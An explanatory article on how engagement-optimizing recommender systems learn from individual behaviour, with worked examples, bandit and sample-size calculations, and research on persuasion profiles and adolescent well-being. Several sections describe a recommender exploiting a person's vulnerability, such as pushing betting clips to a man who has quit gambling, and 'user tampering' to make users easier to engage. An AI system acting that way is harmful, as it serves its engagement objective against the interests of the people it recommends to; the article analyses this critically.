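# How engagement-optimizing recommenders learn individual users' vulnerabilities

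## How a recommender learns from one person's behaviour

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person from a large collection of videos, posts, songs or products. Social media feeds, streaming services and online shops all use them. Most recommenders learn from behaviour, and the companies that operate them judge them largely by engagement, which is recorded behaviour that a platform counts as success, such as watch time, clicks, likes and return visits. Engagement also brings in revenue. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, note that one of China's largest short-video apps earns its income from advertising, virtual gifts and sales commissions, all of which depends on how much people use the app.

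A recommender that optimizes for engagement might learn what a particular person has trouble resisting and then show them more of it. Whether it does, and how fast, depends on what it records about the person and how it uses that record to choose what to show next.

### From billions of videos to one feed

On the app that Luo and colleagues studied, opening the feed or swiping sends a request to a server. The recommender narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores each one for that user, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more, and spends roughly 1.8 hours in the app. Each video fills the screen and plays automatically, so the user reacts to every recommendation, even if only by swiping. A shop's website gets much less information from a suggestion that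 the customer never looked at.

Engineers call the narrowing step retrieval, or candidate generation. The code X published for its For You feed (X, 2026) draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. To find posts from the rest of the network, a model converts the user's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user's tastes, and converts every post into a list of the same length. The posts whose numbers best match the user's become candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts.

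Ranking comes next. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways, and a formula adds up the predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is a predicted response, and each w is a weight for how much the platform values that response. X predicts fifteen actions, including liking, replying, sharing and lingering on a post. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Instagram Feed uses the same kind of weighted sum and that its late ranking stage scores a few hundred candidates per request. Meta sets those weights with an automated search that tries different settings in live experiments and looks for gains on a few headline metrics.

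Suppose a viewer, Dana, opens a video app, and the ranker receives three candidate videos. The weights in this invented example are 2 for finishing a video, 1 for a like, 3 for a share and −5 for tapping "not interested".

| Video | Finish | Like | Share | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| Football | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
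| Weight loss | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The recommender shows Dana a cooking video, then a football video, then one about weight loss. She swipes the cooking video away after two seconds and leaves the football video halfway through. She watches the weight-loss video to the end and lets it replay.

She has tapped nothing, so the system has only implicit signals and must infer her preferences from what she did. An explicit signal is a deliberate expression of opinion, such as a like, a follow or a tap on "not interested". Implicit signals are far more plentiful, and they can also count against an item. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), a study at Pinterest, found that people who open an image for less than a second seldom save anything afterwards and often leave soon after. Pinterest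 now treats such quick exits as negative feedback.

Implicit signals are ambiguous because different motives can produce the same behaviour. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes two students who click on the same three articles about campus politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because her friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both. Dana's replay is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether she was glad she watched.

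### Shared parameters and one person's record

Every prediction in the table combines information about people in general with information about Dana. The model's parameters are numbers fitted to the logged behaviour of all users, and every account shares them. The platform also keeps a record of what Dana did, either as a list of past actions or as a vector computed from that list. In symbols, the prediction is p = f_θ(h, v, c), where θ is the shared parameters, h is Dana's record, v is the video and c is the context, such as the time of day.

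After Dana's session, h has three new entries and θ is unchanged. The model may now predict a 0.70 chance that she finishes a weight-loss video, up from 0.45, and a 0.40 chance that she finishes a cooking video, down from 0.50. With the other predictions unchanged, weight loss scores 1.25, football 1.05 and cooking 0.91, so the order of the feed has reversed. A real model's predictions may change much less after one video. This is per-user adaptation, a change in what one person receives based on that person's own recorded behaviour, and it took no retraining. The model can adapt this way because it was trained on the behaviour of many other people who replayed a similar video. Using other people's behaviour to predict one person's is known as collaborative filtering.

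*SequenceO1* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a user of Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, can easily accumulate around 100,000 interactions in a year. At every request, Douyin's ranker processes the user's latest 10,000 interactions directly. It also compresses up to 100,000 past actions into a summary of fixed size. All users share the parameters that do the compressing, but each summary depends only on one user's history. The servers may reuse a summary for up to an hour, but they update the recent actions for every request. In a month-long live test, the new design raised viewing time on Douyin by 1.5%. The previous design already used 10,000 recent actions and a cruder summary of older ones, so the 1.5% measures only the gain from better use of long-term history.

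Google has built something similar for a short-video platform with billions of users. *Beyond Item IDs* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast module that processes the latest interactions and a slower one that summarizes up to 2,000 past views. X relies most heavily on the user's record. Its engineers removed all hand-designed features and use a single large model to determine relevance from the user's sequence of likes, replies and other actions.

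Some recommenders have parameters that are personal rather than shared. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a model whose inputs include the user's last 20 actions, 256 videos that drew a strong positive response, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. The model also has a vector of 64 numbers for each account, which counts as a parameter because it is set by training, even though it belongs to one person.

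Dana's evening also affects the recommender through retraining, which is slower. The system logs her reactions with everyone else's and uses them in the next update of θ. Kuaishou's training pipeline handles about 18 billion examples a day, so one person hardly changes the shared parameters. Her own record has more influence on the predictions made for her. On Instagram Feed, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking, but only 0.15 for follows. Much of the like prediction reflects the viewer's habit and would be similar for almost any post.

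### Trying things out: bandits

A ranker that always shows the highest-scoring video can stay wrong about someone for a long time, because it learns nothing about their reaction to kinds of video it never shows. The standard model for this is the bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only the result of the option it picked.

Suppose Dana would finish 40% of cooking videos, 40% of football videos and 70% of weight-loss videos, but the system starts without this information. Choosing an option to learn about it is called exploration, and choosing the one that looks best so far is called exploitation, a technical term that doesn't imply taking advantage of anyone. If the system shows her ten videos of each kind, she would be expected to finish 4 + 4 + 7 = 15 of them. With thirty weight-loss videos, the expected total would have been 21. The difference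 of 6 is the system's regret, which is the reward lost during learning compared with always choosing the best option.

Exploring too little can lose more finished videos than exploring too much. A system that settled on cooking after a lucky start would lose 0.3 finished videos per showing, or 120 over a day of 400 videos, and would never correct the mistake. A system that had found the right answer but still picked at random 10% of the time would lose about 8 a day. Better algorithms explore less as their estimates become more precise, and theorists have calculated how slowly regret can grow as a result.

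A contextual bandit also takes the circumstances into account before each choice. Dana might finish 80% of weight-loss videos after midnight and 30% at noon, and a contextual bandit can learn to treat the two times differently. It still makes a strong assumption. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) points out that the theory takes each new context to be independent of what the system did before, which means assuming that nothing the system shows Dana today will change her tomorrow.

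Recommenders seem to under-explore in practice. In spring 2022, the platform that Luo and colleagues studied ran a campaign in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the ranker gave these videos a small bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, against 2% of the control group. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use rose by 2.18%, with some of the increase lasting for weeks after the bonus ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration. They argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that these users' reactions to the reminders corrected the error. The experiment establishes that the bonus raised use, but the explanation of what changed inside the recommender is inferred from exposure and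 viewing logs, which it fits well.

### Rewards that arrive later

Reinforcement learning drops the assumption that choices have no after-effects. Kasirzadeh and Evans set out its parts for a media feed. The state is what the system has on file about the user's recent behaviour. An action is a recommendation. The reward is a number, usually an engagement measure such as a click or a like, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state after a given action. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the total reward over time as large as possible:

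r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The planning horizon is how far ahead the sum of rewards extends. Matveev and colleagues at the Russian company VK use γ = 0.9 for music recommendation, so a like ten tracks from now is worth about a third of a like now. Their reward is 1 for a like, plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track played. With γ = 0, only the reward from the present item counts, which is the bandit case.

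How far ahead a recommender looks can change what it recommends. Imagine that Dana has a 0.7 chance of finishing a weight-loss video, but it leaves her restless, so her chance of finishing each of the next two videos is 0.3. She has a 0.4 chance of finishing a cooking video, followed by two at 0.6 each. A system that counts only the present video picks weight loss. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the totals are 1.21 for weight loss and 1.43 for cooking, so the system picks cooking. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.62. In this example, looking further ahead favours the calmer video, but the same calculation would also favour an early recommendation that made Dana easier to engage later. The term "user tampering" refers to this concern.

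### What large platforms have said they use

Most ranking on large platforms is supervised prediction, in which a model learns from past examples with known outcomes and estimates the same outcomes for new items. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper about Instagram Reels and Facebook Video, describes combining predicted likes, follows, shares and watch time into one score per item, and calls this the general framework of state-of-the-art products. Douyin's ranker also trains on outcomes such as finishing, clicking and skipping. According to *Tokens are All You Need* (2026), YouTube's ranker performs several prediction tasks and takes the viewer's watch history as input. Newer systems that generate candidates directly, much as a language model generates words, have not replaced ranking models everywhere. In *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), such a generator supplies 57%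 of what Kwai users in Brazil see, and separate ranking stages still follow it.

Recommenders use reinforcement learning, but more narrowly than its name suggests. Kasirzadeh and Evans noted in 2023 that platforms such as Facebook had begun to integrate it. The best-documented early case is a YouTube system from 2019. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the system's learned policy was only one of the recommender's many candidate generators. Kuaishou's OneRec, which handled about a quarter of requests on the company's main apps in 2025, also trains with reinforcement learning, but its preference reward scores each video separately. Matveev and colleagues argue that this aligns the generator with the ranker but does little to optimize long-term reward. Meta's new method for Reels looks ahead over a list of about ten videos.

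Longer horizons are used mostly in research and in particular components. *SaFRO* (2026), a paper on short-video search, surveys work in which a learned policy sets the weights in the scoring formula separately for each user to maximize cumulative engagement. Such a policy would combine a long horizon with per-user adaptation. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) cites computing overhead and instability in production as practical obstacles, and Wang and colleagues add the amount of interaction data required and the enormous number of possible actions.

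A recommender can favour whatever tends to bring people back without planning a sequence of recommendations for any of them. Pinterest would ideally maximize a discounted sum of return visits. Wang and colleagues replace that objective with behaviour within a session that predicts those visits, such as saving images or exploring related ones in depth. The ranking models learn to predict this behaviour through ordinary supervised learning, and Pinterest uses them in its home feed, search and notifications. According to *GenRec* (2026), Netflix gives more weight in training to viewing that its reward models associate with long-term satisfaction, and finds this easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning.

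## What counts as an individual vulnerability and as exploiting it

When Dana replayed a weight-loss video, the recommender moved similar videos to the top of her feed. She may have found a new interest, or she may be recovering from an eating disorder and trying to avoid such videos. The system would adapt the same way in both cases, but it would gain from a vulnerability only in the second.

Critics often accuse recommenders of exploiting vulnerabilities, but they use the phrase loosely. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) uses it for infinite scroll and autoplay, which work on nearly everyone, for taking advantage of adolescents' immature impulse control, and for feeds that lead people interested in mental health towards distressing videos. A company can build autoplay without learning anything about a particular person, so autoplay's success is not evidence that recommenders learn individual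 weaknesses.

### Susceptibility, vulnerability and exploit

Susceptibility is how strongly one person's behaviour responds to a given kind of content, timing or appeal. For person i and action a, such as showing a betting clip, it is the difference

s_i(a) = (expected engagement of i after a) − (expected engagement of i after an ordinary item)

The term is neutral. Someone who always listens to a Bach fugue to the end is highly susceptible to Bach.

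A vulnerability is a susceptibility that lets someone or something lead a person to act against interests they would affirm on reflection. The person's own considered view determines what those interests are, rather than the opinion of a doctor, a parent or the platform.

An exploit is an action or sequence of actions that raises the system's reward through a vulnerability. A video that upsets Dana so much that she closes the app may harm her, but it isn't an exploit because it doesn't raise the system's reward. The definition doesn't require intent. Some philosophers use the stricter concept of manipulation, which *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) summarizes as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. A ranking formula has no ends of its own, so it is easier to show that a recommender exploits someone than that it manipulates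 them.

Exploits also differ in how many people they work on. Suppose that a betting clip holds the average viewer 2 seconds longer than an ordinary video, the average young man 5 seconds longer, and one young man, Tom, 40 seconds longer. His susceptibility has three parts:

s_i(a) = m(a) + g(a) + d_i(a) = 2 + 3 + 35

Here m is the average effect on everyone, g is the extra effect on Tom's group, and d is what remains for Tom alone. An exploit is universal, group-level or individual depending on which of these makes up most of the gain. A platform can estimate m with an A/B test, a randomized experiment that compares versions of a product across groups of users. It can estimate g by breaking down the results by age and sex. It needs Tom's own record to estimate d.

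The split between g and d depends on how narrowly we define the groups. If Tom belongs to a group of men who used to bet and have stopped, they may all share much of the 35 seconds. Recommenders can infer such a group from behaviour without naming it. The group is then a latent type, an unobserved category of users who respond alike. A weakness that seems unique to Tom may be one the system has already learned from the records of thousands of similar men.

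### Four cases

Vulnerability belongs to a person in combination with some content, timing or appeal, so sorting people into the vulnerable and the rest is misleading. Suppose a woman who builds model railways watches every railway video she sees, and her feed fills up with them. She is highly susceptible to these videos, but she would approve of the result, so this is not a vulnerability. If the videos keep her up until two in the morning and she regrets the lost sleep, she is vulnerable, but only to railway videos late at night.

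Tom has given up gambling and resolved to avoid anything to do with it, but he watches betting clips when they appear. A feed that gains viewing time by showing him these clips exploits a vulnerability, whether or not he places a bet. It could do this without having learned anything about him, for example if the platform promoted a betting clip to every user on the day of a cup final. Showing that a recommender *learned* to exploit Tom therefore also requires evidence that his own behaviour changed what it showed him.

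A widower watches videos about bereavement for an hour every night. He might say that they are his only company, or that they keep him awake and he wishes they would stop appearing. The definition can't be applied to his case until he has considered the matter, and his answer in the first month may differ from his answer a year later.

The last case is a woman who spends four hours a day on celebrity gossip. Her friends deplore the habit, but she has thought about their objections and is content. Under the definition, she has no vulnerability here, even if the habit is bad for her health, so critics must object to it on other grounds. This is a drawback of using people's own standards. A harder problem arises if years of recommendations led her to approve of the habit, because her reflection is then partly a product of the feed. But outside influence doesn't by itself discredit her view,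 since, as Brown points out, people form their considered desires over a lifetime, often with advice from others.

### Wanting and being unable to stop

All four people would leave similar logs, with long viewing times, few early exits and frequent returns. These logs are as ambiguous as Dana's replay. In Brown's example, a viewer scrolls past one video and spends twelve seconds on the next. The viewer may have enjoyed the second video, may consider it a waste of time, or may not have watched it because a spouse had started a conversation. In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen made the same point about smokers. Someone watching a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

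Brown explains the difference with a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A first-order desire is a spontaneous want, such as wanting a cigarette. A second-order desire is a want about one's wants, such as wishing not to crave cigarettes. Frankfurt's unwilling addict acts on a first-order desire that he rejects at the second order, and so fails to do what he most identifies with. Brown argues that recommenders promote this conflict by design. The behaviour they learn from is poor evidence of second-order desires, so they serve the spontaneous want even when the person rejects it.

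The damage depends on how often the two levels conflict. If people mostly endorse what they watch, a system that follows their behaviour will usually serve both. Brown cites a self-control experiment as evidence that conflict is common, but we can't tell from the philosophical argument how common it is.

Brown also describes feeds that helped people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian and bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". A recommender can thus respond to a susceptibility that a person hasn't yet acknowledged but later welcomes, so a strong response that surprises the person is not enough to show a vulnerability.

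### A model of a divided user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the conflict mathematically. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted a refill.

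The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
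- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 is still interested.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A session begins with items that system 2 wants. There are 1/(1 − q) of these on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. System 2 is then finished, but the user leaves only when system 1 also loses interest. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. The expected session length T and the expected net benefit S are therefore

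T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. The table applies these formulas to four invented feeds, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
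| Most moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that tested the second and third feeds against the first would see the average session grow from 5 items to 8 in both tests. One change makes the user better off and the other worse off, but the platform can't tell which is which from session length. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, and it still goes wrong because it observes session length (T) and not how well off the user is (S).

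The last row illustrates one of their theorems. If a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero net benefit. If the content is any more moreish, the user quits entirely and engagement falls to zero. The risk of losing users therefore limits exploitation, but only after the user has lost the whole benefit of the app. Real content rarely varies in just one respect. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, and in that case some increase in p can leave the user better off.

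The theorem assumes that users can predict how a visit will go and stay away if it isn't worthwhile. Someone with a compulsion may not be able to do either. The model also leaves out any lasting effect of past viewing, which formal models of addiction include.

Kleinberg and colleagues analyse a single user but note that people differ in their inner conflicts, since some find nuts hard to resist and others don't. The model can represent individual vulnerability if each person has a separate p for each kind of content. Tom might have a p of 0.75 for betting clips, while most viewers have 0.1. A system that learned by trial and error to lengthen each person's sessions would then tend to show Tom betting clips, even if it had no representation of gambling or of his wish to stop.

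### Persuasion profiles

Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles proposed recording individual susceptibilities deliberately. Their persuasion profile estimates how well different ways of making a request work on one person. For example, once an ordinary recommender has chosen a book, a shop can promote it by mentioning that experts admire it (authority), that many people have bought it (consensus) or that few copies are left (scarcity). A persuasion profile helps the shop choose which of these to mention to a particular customer.

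Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, asked 179 students to rate science-fiction novels, each with a short message about why it had been chosen. Authority and consensus messages raised the ratings on average, but the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41% of the students. Noise in the individual estimates probably inflated that share, though the negative effect was statistically significant for 13%. In a second experiment, 70 students rated books in three sessions about a week apart, and the differences between students persisted. Age, gender and personality questionnaires accounted for only part of the variation, so the students' responses contained information that a conventional marketing profile would have missed.

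Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, explain how to build such a profile from behaviour. For each person and each kind of message, the system estimates the chance of success as

(k + Mμ)/(n + M)

where n is how often the person has received that kind of message, k is how often it worked, μ is its success rate among people in general, and M sets how much weight that general rate receives. Suppose that authority messages work 70% of the time in general and M is 10. If Tom has responded to 3 out of 10, the estimate for him is (3 + 7)/20, or 50%. After 27 responses to 90 messages it is 34%, close to his own rate of 30%. The system chooses the next message with a bandit algorithm, which draws a random value from the range of plausible success rates for each kind and uses the kind with the highest draw.

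They tested the method on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service, who each received about nine emails reminding them to upload data from an activity monitor. The success rate fell over successive reminders, but more slowly with adaptive messages than with the standard email or the message that had scored best in a pretest. Adaptive messages also did slightly better than randomly varied ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). This last comparison is more informative because it separates the benefit of learning about each person from the benefit of variety. Kaptein's *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* reports higher revenue in an online shop with profiles than without them.

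None of this shows exploitation, because the fitness users had signed up to become more active and the reminders served that goal. But a profile describes how to make a request, whatever the request is for, so a company could use the same estimates to sell Tom a bet.

### How much people differ

The experiments on persuasion measured attitudes and uploads. Ine Beyens, Patti Valkenburg and their colleagues in the Netherlands have studied how adolescents' social media use relates to their feelings, which is closer to measuring harm. They survey each person many times and estimate the effect on that person separately.

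Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, collected 2,155 surveys from 63 adolescents over a week, about 34 each. On average, participants felt no better or worse after browsing without posting or messaging, but 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and 44% showed little or no difference.

A larger study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), found effects that were much more similar across people. It followed 479 adolescents for 100 days in 2023 and collected 44,211 diary entries, about 92 per person. More time on social media went with lower well-being for 64% of the adolescents, higher well-being for 11%, and no appreciable change for 24%. TikTok had a negative effect on more than two-thirds of its users and a positive one on fewer than 5%, while Snapchat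 had a positive effect on 41%. Much of TikTok's apparent harm therefore seems to be shared by its users, like m(a) in the formula for susceptibility. The average effects were small, and because participants reported their use and their mood on the same evening, bad days may also have led to more scrolling.

The individual differences may not last either. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, surveyed 297 adolescents during two three-week periods about six months apart. Participants completed an average of 97 surveys in the first period and 73 in the second. Their average happiness had a correlation of 0.73 between the two periods, but the effect of social media on their happiness had a correlation of only 0.11. Social media had a negative effect on just 3% of them in both periods. A Covid lockdown between the two periods may have changed many people's responses,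 and errors in the individual estimates would also weaken the correlation.

These results are stronger evidence against a fixed list of vulnerable people than against rapid learning. A feed that updates at every request could use a susceptibility that lasts a week. Brown recounts a leaked strategy document in which Facebook claimed it could detect in real time when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". That claim is not evidence that Facebook used these moods to choose what anyone saw.

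### The argument in five premises

The concern about engagement-optimizing recommenders rests on five premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

1. **People differ in their vulnerabilities.** Pouwels and colleagues' findings suggest that many of the differences are temporary, and van der Wal and colleagues' that much of the harm is common to most users.
2. **Vulnerabilities leave traces in engagement data.** The same behaviour can come from enjoyment, compulsion or an interruption, as Brown's twelve-second example shows.
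3. **A system can learn from these traces within the interactions available.** In Kaptein and van Halteren's trial, about nine messages per person were not enough to show a clear advantage over random variation.
4. **Acting on what it has learned raises the system's objective.** In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users who lose too much from their visits stop coming, and the platform loses all their engagement.
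5. **The objective does not count the cost to the person.** Brown quotes the observation that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", since ranking formulas also penalize things such as clickbait and low-quality news.

If all five premises hold, the system will tend to use people's vulnerabilities without anyone intending it. The second premise requires only that the recommender accurately predict that Tom will keep watching. That prediction is enough to put the next betting clip in his feed, even if the recommender hasn't worked out that he is unable to stop. The fifth premise can hold even if the system applies some penalties. A deduction for clickbait, for example, depends on the video, so it lowers a clip's score equally for Tom and for someone who has never wanted to bet.

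## How many interactions it takes to learn one person from scratch

A recommender can learn to exploit a person's weakness only if the person reacts often enough to reveal it. About nine reminders were too few in Kaptein and van Halteren's trial, but a short-video app can record hundreds of reactions in a day. The simplest estimate of how many are enough assumes a system that knows nothing about other users. Every large platform has data on other users, but this estimate gives a baseline for judging how much that data helps.

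### Telling two response rates apart

Suppose Tom, who has given up gambling, would finish 10% of cooking videos and 15% of betting clips. A new system shows him m videos of each kind and compares the shares he finishes. Luck affects both shares, so the observed difference will typically miss the true one by about one standard error:

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / m)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. Researchers usually want a test that reports a difference only 5% of the time when none exists (5% significance) and detects a real difference 80% of the time (80% power). To keep false alarms down to 5%, the test must ignore any observed difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To catch a real difference 80% of the time, the true difference must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. The true difference, D, must therefore be 2.8 standard errors, and solving for m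 gives

m = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / D²

For rates of 10% and 15%, the bracketed term is 0.2175 and D² is 0.0025, so the system needs about 680 trials of each kind. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials.

| Response rates | Trials per option | Total trials | At 200 videos a day | At 2 notifications a day |
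|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 | 120 | Less than a day | 2 months |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,360 | 1 week | Almost 2 years |
| 10% and 12.5% | 2,500 | 5,000 | 25 days | 7 years |
| 10% and 11% | 14,750 | 29,500 | 5 months | 40 years |

These times apply only if every video belongs to one of the two kinds. If one in ten does, learning takes ten weeks instead of one.

The same reasoning works for watch time. The formula becomes m = 15.7 × (σ/D)², where σ is the standard deviation of the person's watch time. In the earlier example, Tom watched a betting clip 40 seconds longer than an ordinary video, so D is 40 seconds. If σ is also 40 seconds, 16 betting clips and 16 ordinary videos are enough to detect the difference. Larger differences take fewer videos to detect, so a system that learns from one person will find that person's strongest susceptibilities first, whether or not they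 are harmful.

A recommender can also act on weaker evidence than a researcher would accept, by favouring whichever kind Tom has finished more often so far. If he finishes 10% of one kind and 15% of the other, about 60 trials of each give it an 80% chance of favouring the right one. If the rates are 10% and 30%, five or six of each are enough. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) distinguishes between a company that tests two versions of a website to identify the better one with a stated confidence, and a bandit algorithm designed to collect as much reward as it can while it is still learning. A feed is closer to the second. An investigator would need the 1,360 trials to establish Tom's preference, but a feed could profit from it well before then.

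### More than two options

Theorists have proved that for every algorithm that chooses n times among K options, there is some set of response rates for which its expected regret (the reward lost while learning) is at least (1/20)√(Kn).

*On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) outlines why a system making n choices among K options can lose about √(Kn) in total reward. At least one option gets no more than n/K trials, and an average over that many trials is accurate only to about √(K/n). The system therefore can't reliably tell whether that option is better than the rest by that amount. If it is, the system loses about √(K/n) on nearly every choice.

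A recommender choosing among 20 kinds of video can still miss one kind's lead of about 22 percentage points after 400 videos, and a lead of 5 points after 8,000. Doubling the number of kinds doubles the number of videos needed to reach the same average loss.

That bound assumes the hardest possible set of response rates, but many people have some obvious likes and dislikes. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a bound that depends on the actual gaps between options. As Kaufmann and Garivier state it, an algorithm that does well for every possible user must, in the long run, try each inferior option at least about

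ln(n) / d

times. The quantity d, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily one can distinguish responses to the inferior option from responses to the best one. For small gaps it is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, as in the sample-size formula.

The logarithm comes from the need to avoid giving up on a good option too early. Suppose an option has done badly in m trials. The chance that an option as good as the best would produce such a poor record is about e^(−dm). Dropping the option by mistake may make all n choices worse, so this chance must fall to about 1/n, which takes ln(n)/d trials.

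If Tom finishes 30% of betting clips and 10% of cooking videos, d is about 0.116. The bound is then about 80 cooking videos in 10,000 choices and about 100 in 100,000, so the number needed for learning grows slowly. If he finishes 15% of betting clips instead, the figures are about 850 and 1,060. The bound is exact only for very long runs, so these figures are rough. It also doesn't cover systems that do well for some users by luck. A system that showed everyone only betting clips would have no regret with Tom but a lot with most other people.

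When two options are nearly tied, ln(n)/d becomes so large that the bound is not very informative for a realistic number of choices, and Kaufmann and Garivier consider the √(Kn) bound more useful. A near tie also matters less to the platform, because the worse option performs almost as well as the better one.

### What adaptive choice saves

A system can save many trials by dropping poor options early. Suppose Tom finishes 30% of betting clips, 25% of football videos and 10% of the videos in each of eight other categories. Establishing that he prefers betting to football takes about 1,250 trials of each. A system that tested all ten categories equally would need 12,500 trials, or about two months at 200 videos a day. But 60 trials of each are enough to separate a 10% category from a 30% one. If the system drops the eight weak categories at that point, it needs about 3,000 trials in total,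 or 15 days.

A careful algorithm would use stricter thresholds than this, because it makes many comparisons, any of which could go wrong. It would still save many interactions, mostly by dropping clearly worse options early. With only two close options, it would save far fewer.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, compares the approaches by their regret over n choices. If the system explores on a schedule that ignores the results so far, its regret can grow in proportion to n^(2/3), leaving aside logarithmic factors. Adaptive methods can keep it to about √n. Over a million choices, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, before constants. One common adaptive method picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the highest response rate still plausible given the data. It tries uncertain options often at first and picks weak ones less often as evidence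 accumulates. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that a method of this kind matches Lai and Robbins's limit in long runs.

### Learning about real people: HeartSteps

Some of the most detailed published evidence on learning about one person comes from mobile health, where researchers test apps that learn when to send people advice. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an app that encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to walk more. A bandit algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the person's circumstances five times a day, or 450 times per person over 90 days. Its reward is based on the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes.

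The algorithm learned about each participant separately and updated its estimates every night, but it started with estimates that Liao and colleagues took from an earlier study of 37 people, who each had 210 decision points over 42 days. They argue that most algorithms need so many interactions to perform well that users would lose interest first.

Step counts are also very noisy. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* reports a trial in which patients with high blood pressure had a median of 679 decision points each, about four a day. They took an average of 456 steps in the hour after a decision point, with a standard deviation of 707. If one person's steps varied that much, detecting a 10% increase would take about 7,600 decision points, half of them with a notification, or more than five years at four a day. Even with 187,517 decision points across all patients,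 the trial found no significant average effect of activity notifications on steps.

### People change while the system learns

The calculations so far assume that response rates stay fixed. But in the earlier HeartSteps study, suggestions had less effect the longer people had been taking part, and adolescents' responses to social media also changed over time in Pouwels and colleagues' surveys. If a susceptibility lasts a week, a feed that shows 200 videos a day gets 1,400 trials in that time, and a system that sends two notifications a day gets 14. The feed could detect a large difference in response rates early enough to use it for most of the week, but it would need about the whole week to detect a difference between rates of 10% and 15%.

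An algorithm can follow such changes by giving more weight to recent observations. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) extends its method in this way. Older observations then count for less, so the algorithm has less data to work with at any one time.

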